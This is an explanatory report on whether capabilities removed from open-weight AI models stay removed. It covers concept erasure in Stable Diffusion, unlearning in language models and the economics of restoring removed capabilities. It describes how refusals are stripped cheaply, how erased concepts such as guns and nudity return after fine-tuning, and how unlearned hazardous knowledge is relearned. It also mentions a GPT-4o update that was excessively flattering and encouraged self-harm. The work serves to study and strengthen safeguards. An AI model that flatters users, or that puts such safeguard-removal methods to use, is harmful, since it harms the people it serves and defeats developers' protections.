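# Whether capabilities removed from open-weight AI models stay removed once users want them back

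## What it means to remove a capability and for the removal to last

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies and research groups publish such models for generating text, images and video, and some remove a capability before release, for example an image model's ability to depict nudity or a language model's detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement of what safety researchers should work on, discusses both risks. It reports that incidents of non-consensual "nudification" have greatly increased, largely because open models made video fakery widely accessible. It also reports that several developers no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help with biological weapons, and that others are close to releasing similarly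 capable models with open weights.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further to try to restore a capability the developer removed. Whether anyone tries, and whether it works, depends a good deal on what was removed and how.

### What people do with downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion of them, which fill a file of about 350 gigabytes. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model or change it, even without the training data and training code. Developers usually keep those private, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open source".

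A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could do because it controlled the service through which people used the model. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Such a site can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

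People alter a downloaded model in three main ways. The most direct is fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small dataset. A program compares the model's output with an example, measures the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers call each adjustment a step. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After enough steps, the model learns a style, language or subject that it handled badly before.

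Ordinary fine-tuning produces a whole new set of weights, as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this, and it produces the small files that hobbyists now call LoRAs or adapters. The original weights stay as they are. Training adjusts only a compact correction to them, so that a table of weights W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. With B four columns wide and A four rows high, the two together hold about 98,000. For GPT-3, applying this to only some of the tables cut the file that a user has to store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who already has the base model can add such a file or take it off again. Because BA is a correction to one particular W₀, an adapter belongs to the model for which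 somebody trained it, or to close relatives.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training data. It works best among models fine-tuned from the same base model because, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, their weights tend to lie close enough together that a point between them is also a working model. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the example of merging a model that can write code with one that can speak Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. Merging runs on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and may involve little more than choosing how much of each model to use.

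These alterations accumulate over generations of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, some fine-tuned and many merely compressed to run on smaller machines. A developer who removes a capability from a base model is therefore also making a decision about its descendants, most of which other people will produce.

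### Four things that people call removal

In the loosest sense, "removal" includes blocking a capability with a filter outside the model. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. When a company runs the system on its own servers, the filter checks inputs and outputs, and users cannot switch it off. But a person who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, and the capability is still intact in those weights. Casper and colleagues call disabling the filter trivial. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), which proposes a defence inside the weights, acknowledges that filters are useful in deployment but says they cannot stop anyone from changing the model.

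Refusal training alters the weights. The developer trains the model on forbidden requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. The model's knowledge of the subject largely remains, and removing the refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

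Concept erasure and unlearning are meant to remove a capability from the released weights themselves. Concept erasure edits a trained image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, style or kind of content. Unlearning trains a finished model, usually a language model, to lose chosen knowledge. It is hard to tell whether the capability is gone, because a model can fail every question on a subject and still hold most of what it needs to answer them. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research on language models and found that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning had regularly undone leading methods. The creators of new defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples, but when other people tested them, the best defences held for several hundred steps. Such a quick return suggests that fine-tuning uncovers knowledge the model still had, rather than teaching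 it again.

Data filtering should leave little to uncover, because the developer removes the material before training begins. The model still learns from whatever slips past the filter and from neighbouring subjects, so one trained without any text on weaponised viruses has probably still learned a great deal of ordinary biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as with the best methods applied after training.

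Researchers disagree about what such a result means. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. Two sets of weights can give identical answers at release and still relearn at very different speeds. In tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the team was able to make the filtered model's advantage vanish or even reverse without changing either model's outputs at release. Those tests covered 293 training steps, far short of 10,000, so they leave open how well filtering holds up under longer retraining. But they do show that the speed of relearning is not a reliable direct measure of how much knowledge is left.

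Outside filters and refusal training stop a model from using a capability, whereas erasure, unlearning and data filtering try to make the model incapable. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated willingness from ability in a small study of one family of coding models, which they asked to add a known type of security flaw to safe programs. The largest model refused every time, but with its refusals removed it succeeded in 88 to 97 per cent of attempts. The smallest model, which had hardly ever refused, succeeded in 25 to 48 per cent. Removing refusals let the models use skills they already had but did not give them new ones.

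Much of what the public hears about broken safeguards concerns models trained to refuse, rather than models that lack a capability. Most of the thousands of altered text models in circulation have been tuned to stop refusing, and the $200 experiment was also about refusal. Neither is good evidence of how much it would cost to restore a capability that the weights lack. A model that gives a useless answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may have been trained to give useless answers, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside. Retraining the model on the subject and measuring how quickly the capability returns is more informative, even with the caveat from Rosati and colleagues. Developers seldom publish the results of that test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported them before release.

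Whether a model "cannot" do something is also a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical question is how much fine-tuning and data it takes.

### Durability and survival among users

Durability is how much data, computation, skill and money it takes to restore a removed capability in one model. Researchers can measure parts of it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained language models of up to about a billion parameters on data with medical documents filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of further training on PubMed, a database of medical research, each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

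| Treatment of the largest model | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Data filtering alone | 100,000 |
| Data filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Data filtering, with medical knowledge repeatedly suppressed during the original training | 2,090,000 |

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, suppression during training, multiplied the amount of text a model needed to regain the capability by twenty, to two million tokens. That is a large gain over other methods, but two million tokens is the length of fifteen or twenty novels, and about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training text. The figure also looks odd next to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two projects used different subjects, models and thresholds for recovery, and a durability figure means very little without the test that produced it.

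The number of training tokens is also an imprecise measure of effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data is a serious obstacle. It plainly isn't for some subjects, such as nudity. For others, getting the data may take most of the effort, and someone who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell good data from bad.

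Survival among users is how far a removal still holds in the copies and rival models that people use. Measuring it requires counts of variants and downloads from many places, which no experiment on a single model can provide. It also requires some knowledge of which files people run after downloading them, which is hard to get for models that nobody monitors centrally.

Durability is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. Suppose a developer erases a defunct airline's logo from an image model so poorly that an hour of fine-tuning would bring it back. If nobody misses the logo, it will still be gone in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report* observes more generally that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Now suppose a developer filters nudity out of an image model so thoroughly that every attempt to restore it gives poor results.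 If the people who wanted nudity move to another open model that never lost it, the removal has failed among users even though it held up in the laboratory.

### When somebody pays for a restoration

Most users will never fine-tune a model, and they don't need to in order to regain a removed capability. Let *c* be the cost of restoring a capability in a given model, including the restorer's time, and *v* be what the restored capability is worth to a particular person. Restoration is worthwhile once *v* exceeds *c* for one person, or once a group whose combined values exceed *c* manages to collect the money. If whoever pays then publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it, much as people can copy protected material once someone else has broken the copy protection. With an adapter, the download may be a few dozen megabytes.

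Whether a removal lasts thus depends on whoever most wants the capability back among those able to restore it, and hardly at all on the average user. A developer can raise *c* but can't control how much people value the capability. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges this by describing the remaining risk as depending partly on the resources and goals of outsiders.

Whether a removed capability stays removed can depend on who pays to restore it. Suppose that restoring it costs $5,000 and that ten thousand people would each value it at $2. Together they value it at $20,000, four times the cost, but none of them would spend $5,000 on it alone, so the capability stays removed if each acts alone.

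If there is also one enthusiast who values the capability at $6,000, that person can pay the $5,000 to restore it and come out $1,000 ahead. If the enthusiast then puts the restored model online, the other ten thousand users only have to download it. If the enthusiast keeps it private, the removal has failed for only one user.

Without an enthusiast, a pooled fund could cover the cost with fifty cents from each of the ten thousand people. But everyone gets the file whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If contributors give the full $2, the fund needs 2,500 people, a quarter of the group. A scattered community probably would not reach that, though a well-organised one with a trusted fundraiser might.

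The cost of restoring a capability affects who would pay to do it. If the removal were twenty times as durable, so that restoration cost $100,000, neither the enthusiast nor the fund would pay, but a company that expected to earn more than that from the restored model still would. If restoration cost $50, a single hobbyist who cared a little would be enough to bring the capability back.

Downloading the restored file also takes time. Suppose hosting sites delist it, and finding another copy takes an evening that people value at more than $2. The removal then lasts for nearly all of the ten thousand, even though a restored version exists.

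Rival models lower the value of restoring a capability. If a comparable model has the capability and switching to it takes $1 worth of effort, nobody, including the enthusiast, will value the restoration at more than $1. No restored version will then appear, whether restoration costs $5,000 or $50. Someone who finds no restored version on the sharing sites would be wrong to conclude that the removal was durable, because the people who wanted the capability will have switched to the rival model.

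## Experiments on image models: erased concepts after further fine-tuning

The durability of a removal is simple to test in image models. If a developer has erased guns from a model, a researcher can prompt it for a picture of a gun, fine-tune it on something else, and prompt it again. Since 2024 several groups have run this test, nearly always on Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Erased concepts often came back, sometimes after training on pictures that did not contain them. How often they came back depended heavily on the erasure method.

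### How words steer a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a captioned picture with random noise, the model predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and subtracts a little of it.

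Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, outline how the prompt comes in. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word. The network that predicts the noise has layers that match each part of the unfinished picture against each word. Such a layer adds

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

to the network's working description of the picture. The layer computes Q from the picture, and K and V from the words. QKᵀ scores how well each part of the picture matches each word, d is a scaling constant, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. Each part of the picture then receives information from V in those proportions. This is cross-attention, and it is how the word "gun" comes to produce the shape of a gun. Each layer makes several such comparisons side by side with different weights, and each comparison is known as an attention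 head.

A developer can stop an image model from drawing guns either by damaging its ability to draw the shape or by cutting the connection between the word "gun" and the shape. The model's outputs look the same either way until somebody trains it further.

### Three families of erasure methods

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, sort the methods into three families. Guidance-based methods train the model to steer away from the concept. The best known is ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It compares the noise that the original model predicts for the prompt "gun" with the noise it predicts for an empty prompt. The difference is the push that the word gives to the picture, and ESD trains the model to push the other way. The prediction it aims for is

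ε(empty) − η [ε(gun) − ε(empty)],

where ε stands for the original model's prediction and η for the strength of the push. A version called ESD-X changes only the cross-attention weights. Another, ESD-U, leaves those alone and changes the rest.

Attention-based methods such as MACE and Forget-Me-Not weaken the concept's influence in the cross-attention layers. MACE changes the effect of the words around an erased name, so that "a portrait of" has the same effect as it would next to a more general term. It then trains an adapter to suppress any remaining attention to the concept.

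Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a closed-form method, meaning that it calculates new cross-attention weights directly from an equation, without training. The new weights might map a celebrity's name to "a person", so that a prompt naming the celebrity produces an image of a generic person.

The families overlap. MACE also uses an equation in part of its method, and Alam and colleagues class ESD with the attention-based methods.

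### Unrelated pictures and deliberate retraining

People often confuse two kinds of experiments on models that have had a concept erased. In one, researchers fine-tune the model on pictures that don't include that concept, as a hobbyist might when teaching a model to draw the family dog. In the other, they train it on the concept itself to bring it back.

If a model can generate guns again after training on pictures of dogs, it must have kept the knowledge of what a gun looks like, because the dog pictures cannot have supplied it. If it was trained on pictures of guns instead, it may have kept that knowledge or learnt it afresh, and the experiment mainly measures how much training it takes to restore the concept.

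*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that erased concepts can return by accident. The team applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and some of them to version 2.1. In the main test, each method erased 100 celebrities. The team then fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Elizabeth Taylor and Jimmy Carter, and used a face-recognition program to check the models' portraits of the erased people. In another test, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on pictures of subjects such as trout, bees and roses.

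| Method | Erased celebrities recognised, before and after fine-tuning | Erased objects recognised, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff (also erases by training) | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

With ESD, fine-tuning undid the erasure almost completely. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning, rather than 1,000, were enough to bring them back to some extent. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, for fewer than one per cent of prompts, a model produced an erased object that nobody had asked for, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane.

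The "unrelated" training pictures did resemble the test portraits, though. Portraits of ten celebrities are much closer to portraits of a hundred others than pictures of a dog would be, and their captions had the same form as the test prompts ("A portrait of" and a name). Training on them may have restored a general link between famous names and particular faces. The object test is harder to explain this way, since trout and roses look nothing like cars.

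UCE withstood fine-tuning in both tests. The erased celebrities did not reappear even when the team retrained only the cross-attention weights that UCE had edited. Fine-tuning also made little difference on violent, hateful and similar content, but UCE had failed to remove that content in the first place. A detector flagged 65 per cent of the pictures before fine-tuning and 67 per cent after.

### A simplified model of the return

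To explain why unrelated training could revive a concept, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, one that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single table of weights W. They write the noisy picture as

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε,

where x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α_t falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). Training makes the average of |W x_t − ε|² as small as it can. A picture here is just a long list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with many directions, and an erased concept C is a set of those directions along which W has become zero.

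Fine-tuning on new pictures changes W again, along a set of directions S that depends on the pictures. The team proved that the pull on W within the erased directions is at least

2 √(1 − α_t) √γ,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far S overlaps with C. How much W then changes depends on how strongly the training objective resists. The guaranteed change is proportional to

√(1 − α_t) √γ / (α_t λ + 1 − α_t),

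where λ is the greatest variance of the new pictures along any erased direction. Take α_t = 0.9 and complete overlap. With λ = 1 the expression comes to about 0.3, and with λ = 0.01 to about 2.9. A weak pull can thus produce a large change in directions along which the new pictures hardly vary.

The formula supports a narrower claim than Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that some return is inevitable wherever the overlap is not zero. γ is the smallest overlap found anywhere in S, so if the new pictures pull in even one direction that misses C entirely, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The simplified model also has no prompts, so it can represent a lost ability to handle certain shapes but not a broken link between a word and a shape, which is what UCE produces. The model is best read as an illustration of how training on one thing can disturb another.

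### Which weights the erasure changed

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (April 2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a more concrete explanation, based on which weights the erasure altered. They tested four methods on two concepts, golf balls and Vincent van Gogh's painting style. They fine-tuned in ten stages, adding about 50 pictures at each. They counted a concept as back once a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of the model's pictures and a second score, measuring how well the pictures matched their prompts, had nearly reached the original model's.

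| Method | Golf ball returned | Van Gogh style returned |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-U | Stage 1 (50 pictures) | Stage 6 |
| ESD-X | Stage 4 | Never |
| UCE | Erasure had failed (80% still recognised) | Never |
| Receler (adds small trained erasers to the model) | Never | Never |

The design comes from *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025), which found that erased concepts came back under every method it examined. The training pictures are ordered from the concepts closest to the erased one to the most distant. *The Illusion of Unlearning* used ten concepts related to the golf ball or to Van Gogh. The 50 pictures that brought golf balls back were therefore the ones most like golf balls, so the experiment falls somewhere between unrelated fine-tuning and deliberate retraining.

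Aladawi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ESD to where each changes the network. ESD-U alters weights throughout the network, outside cross-attention, and ordinary fine-tuning updates those same weights, so it can easily reverse the changes. ESD-X alters only the connection between words and picture, and restoring a precise connection takes more specific training. They also think erased styles stay erased longer than erased objects because a style depends on many parts of the network at once. An object's representation is more compact, so fewer weights have to change to restore it.

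This fits their table, but the celebrity tests in *Unstable Unlearning* count against it as a full explanation. ESD again changed mainly the cross-attention layers, and nearly all the erased celebrities came back, while almost none came back after UCE edited the same layers. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the erased name directly to a more general concept, whereas methods that erase by gradual training make changes that further gradual training can undo. Neither team has isolated the cause, and two concepts on a single model are weak evidence for a theory.

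Aladawi and colleagues also used their explanation to design a defence, projected gradient unlearning, which a developer applies to an erased model before release. The method records the network's responses to things that look like the erased concept and finds the main directions of those responses. It then continues the erasure for 100 steps, removing the part of each update that lies along those directions. This is meant to put the erasure where later training is unlikely to disturb it.

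After this treatment, the Van Gogh style no longer returned under ESD-U. The classifier's highest score fell from 71.4 to 28.6 per cent, just under the 30 per cent that counted as a return. Golf balls still came back, but at stage 4 instead of stage 1. That delay depended on choosing lookalikes such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, since golf balls returned at stage 2 when other sports balls were used. The treatment takes about six minutes, but it does not restrict what users do afterwards. The golf ball result contradicts the paper's statement that later fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure.

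### Guns after four pictures of a dog

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested a much more ordinary use of an image model. They erased the concept of guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by several methods, then customised each resulting model with four pictures of a dog. For this they used 200 steps of DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching a model one particular subject. They then asked each model for pictures of guns. They also repeated the customisation with an adapter in place of DreamBooth.

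| Method | Success rate for "gun" before | After DreamBooth | After an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The success rate is the share of prompts that produced a recognisable gun. Under ESD it rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after training only on pictures of a dog, which is hard to explain unless the model had kept its knowledge of guns. The erased celebrities returned far more fully, perhaps because the training on guns' unrelated subject was shorter and a dog has less in common with a gun than one celebrity has with another. All the rates in the table are multiples of 0.02, so the test may have used fifty prompts. If it did, 0.06 is three pictures, and SHACE and ResAlign differ by one picture after DreamBooth.

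ResAlign and SHACE are both attempts to make erasure survive this kind of use. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed ResAlign after finding that harmless fine-tuning could bring an erased model's harmful output close to its original level. During erasure, ResAlign simulates what users might do later and adds a penalty for any harm that comes back. In outline it minimises

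harm now + a × (loss of ordinary ability) + b × (harm after simulated fine-tuning − harm now),

where a and b set the balance. Following every step of the simulated fine-tuning would take far too much memory, so the method approximates the outcome as the best solution close to the starting weights. It also varies the simulated data and training settings, in the hope that the protection will carry over to others.

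Li, Xiong and colleagues propose SHACE, an erasure method based on how stable each attention head is during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the original model on five everyday subjects in three ways and measured each head's output throughout. They call a head stable if its output keeps roughly the same directions and strength. When they fine-tuned models with erased concepts, the outputs of the stable heads stayed closer to those of the original model than other heads' outputs did. They argue that an erasure that relies on changing stable heads is therefore likely to be reversed. SHACE leaves the thirty most stable heads unchanged and makes its changes elsewhere.

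Sparing heads clearly helped. When the same erasure spared none, the success rate for guns rose from 0.00 to 0.34 after fine-tuning on the dog pictures. There is much less evidence that the spared heads must be *stable*. Sparing thirty random heads, or the thirty least stable, gave a rate of 0.04 after fine-tuning, slightly better than the 0.06 for the stable ones. The stable heads did better only on prompts that an attacker had optimised to get around the erasure. On those, the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.16 with SHACE and from 0.34 to 0.42 with random heads, so most of the gap existed before fine-tuning. Limiting how many attention heads an erasure can change may matter more than which ones it spares.

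Dogs were also among the five subjects used to pick the stable heads, which might have favoured SHACE. But the rate was 0.04 when the team customised the model with pictures of a person or a vase instead. It reached only 0.08 after 600 steps on the dog.

The method of erasure again made a large difference with nudity. ESD left a success rate of 0.44 even before fine-tuning on the dog pictures, and 0.50 after. UCE went from 0.28 to 0.54, a much worse result than it had with guns or celebrities, while SHACE went from 0.02 to 0.06. Nudity has no single name that an edit can redirect, and the test prompts included phrases such as "Greek goddess posing for a painter". The detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so these rates overstate how often the models produced what most people would call nudity.

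### Newer models and the reliability of detectors

All the experiments so far used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. *SPQR* extends the comparison to two later models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. Alam and colleagues tested eleven erasure methods on version 1.5, four on XL and two on version 3. They fine-tuned each model on harmless captioned pictures, then gave it prompts for sexual, violent and other harmful content. UCE held up better than ESD on all three models. RECE, which builds on UCE, was the most robust method on version 1.5.

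The robustness score is useful mainly for ranking methods. A score of 0.5 means no change in harm, and a higher score means that harm fell. ESD scored 0.68 on version 1.5 and 0.56 on version 3, which, taken literally, would mean that fine-tuning made both models slightly safer. The comparison suggests that UCE's relative strength is not limited to one old model, but it gives no usable estimate of how much harmful content returned.

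Six of the eleven methods were more robust when the team trained an adapter than when it retrained all the weights, and four were less robust. Most methods were also less robust when the new captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. UCE's score fell from 0.94 to an average of 0.57.

The person fine-tuning the model may not notice any of this, since the pictures in the *SPQR* tests usually became better and matched their prompts more closely. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) raises the same concern about companies that let customers fine-tune a model as a paid service without releasing its weights.

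These experiments rely on programs of varying quality to classify thousands of pictures. Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 pictures and compared the majority label with the results of the two detectors used in *SPQR*. The detectors wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of safe pictures and missed about 11 per cent of unsafe ones. Alam and colleagues had rejected an older detector, Q16, as unreliable, but Suriyakumar and colleagues had used it for violent and hateful content. Errors of that size are too small to explain a rise from 14 to 95 per cent, but they could easily produce a change of two or three points. Detector results are also weak evidence of whether a restored gun or nude is good enough for anyone to want it.

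### Training on the erased concept itself

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to bring erased concepts back. They erased ten objects, including a church, a French horn and a chain saw, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the model on each object in two ways, either using DreamBooth with pictures of the object or running the ESD procedure in reverse to strengthen the concept.

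The original model produced recognisable objects 75 per cent of the time. ESD cut this to 0.5 per cent, after which reverse training raised it to 77 per cent and DreamBooth to 47 per cent. UCE cut it to 11 per cent, after which reverse training raised it to 49 per cent and DreamBooth to 58 per cent. UCE's resistance to accidental return thus gave limited protection against someone who wanted the concept back. Results varied widely between objects. After UCE, reverse training restored the French horn almost perfectly but raised the tench, a freshwater fish, to only 4.5 per cent, compared with 68 per cent originally.

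In a timing test on the erased concept "cassette player", each restoration took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. In the earlier example of the enthusiast and the ten thousand users, the computing would therefore cost well under a dollar, and the restorer would mainly need time and skill.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the concept dormant in the model, but their DreamBooth results can't establish that, because people use DreamBooth to teach models things they have never seen. *Erased or Dormant?* doesn't compare the erased models with one that had never learnt about chain saws, which a fair test would require. The dog and trout experiments are better evidence for dormancy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found something similar in image classifiers, where unlearning methods often appear to succeed because the final layer no longer matches the features beneath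 it. Liu and Zhang's results for five painting styles are even harder to interpret. Some scores after retraining were more than four times the original model's, so they can't be measuring recovery alone.

Pan, Gao and colleagues had already warned, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, that deliberate retraining could defeat both unlearning and the cleaning of training data. Li, Gu and colleagues cite that work and *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) for the finding that as few as 20 training steps on harmful images can largely restore a model's harmful output.

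*Meta-Unlearning* tries to deter users from restoring erased concepts. Harmless concepts that remain in a model, such as skin, make it easier to relearn a related one such as nudity. The method therefore alters the model so that training on the erased concept also destroys its ability to depict the related ones. Someone who restored nudity would get a model that was bad at drawing people. When Aladawi and colleagues added the method to ESD-U in their staged test, golf balls never returned and the Van Gogh style came back at stage 7, one stage later than without it. Applying the method took about two hours on a large graphics processor. It may also harm legitimate users, since, as Aladawi and colleagues point out, the model can't distinguish their training from a malicious user's.

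Li, Xiong and colleagues do not claim that SHACE can stop deliberate retraining from restoring an erased concept, and they acknowledge that no existing method that erases concepts by changing weights, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against it. When someone trains a model on pictures of guns, every step trains it to draw guns. How far the ability recovers will depend on the pictures, the training method and how long the training lasts.

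## Experiments on language models: relearning what was unlearned

Facts allow a cleaner test than images of whether a model has retained what it was meant to unlearn. If an image model can draw guns after training on pictures of them, it may have learned how from those pictures. A researcher can instead teach a language model some of the dates it has supposedly lost and then ask about the others. Knowing the years of some historical events doesn't reveal the years of unrelated ones, so if the model gets the others right, they were still in its weights.

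Since 2024, several groups have run this test or a similar one and found that the standard unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. Some newer methods slow its return, but they need more computing or reduce the model's general ability.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants gone, and the retain set stands for everything the model should keep. Training then minimises

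L_forget + α L_retain,

where L_retain rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and α sets how much that matters. The methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient difference takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverses its sign, so that each step makes the forget text less likely. Another method, maximising entropy, trains the model to treat every possible next word in such text as equally likely.

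The standard example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works inside the network. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks a layer and a random direction u. On the forget set it minimises

‖h − s u‖²,

where h is the representation and s a fixed scale. On the retain set it minimises ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the representation in the original model. A passage on virology then reaches the later layers as noise, while a passage on cooking gets through more or less unchanged.

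*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most later work uses. The test, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that borders on the dangerous material, so that the test itself would not help anyone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. A model that scores near 25 per cent probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could assist one, because the model may be unable to apply what it knows.

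Li and colleagues had closed models in mind. A company that runs its own model can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes it, and can offer approved researchers an unrestricted version. Li and colleagues reported that adversarial prompts failed to recover the unlearned knowledge, which is reassuring for such a company but not for one that publishes its weights.

### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

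Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learnt that. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the weights afterwards should look no different in the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other.

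No one can compute that for a real model, so they estimated it with held-out facts. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta and several sets of facts, including the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. They split each set into five groups of 157 questions, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent.

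The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's, after both have been retrained in the same way. For facts from the model's original training, it was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also produces some correct answers. If the original model scores 60 per cent, pure guessing gives a recovery rate of 42 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent means that about four-fifths of the knowledge beyond guessing had survived. Accuracy on the lost dates was still high after retraining even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent.

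Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented people and birthdays, then removed them. The recovery rate for these facts was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes the facts easier to remove. If so, a method that passes a test on newly taught facts may still fail on knowledge from the model's original training, which is what developers usually want to remove.

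Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31 per cent on the fifth group after training on the other four, so the retraining did not reveal the answers. In another check, they taught the facts to the first half of the network's layers and unlearned them using only the second half, which left the facts intact but hidden. Retraining raised accuracy from 35 to 83 per cent. The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so failing the test is stronger evidence that knowledge remains than passing is that it was removed. The test also cannot be used for skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces.

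This makes a capability easier to restore, because someone with only part of the material that the developer removed can use it to bring back much of the rest.

### Relearning from harmless text

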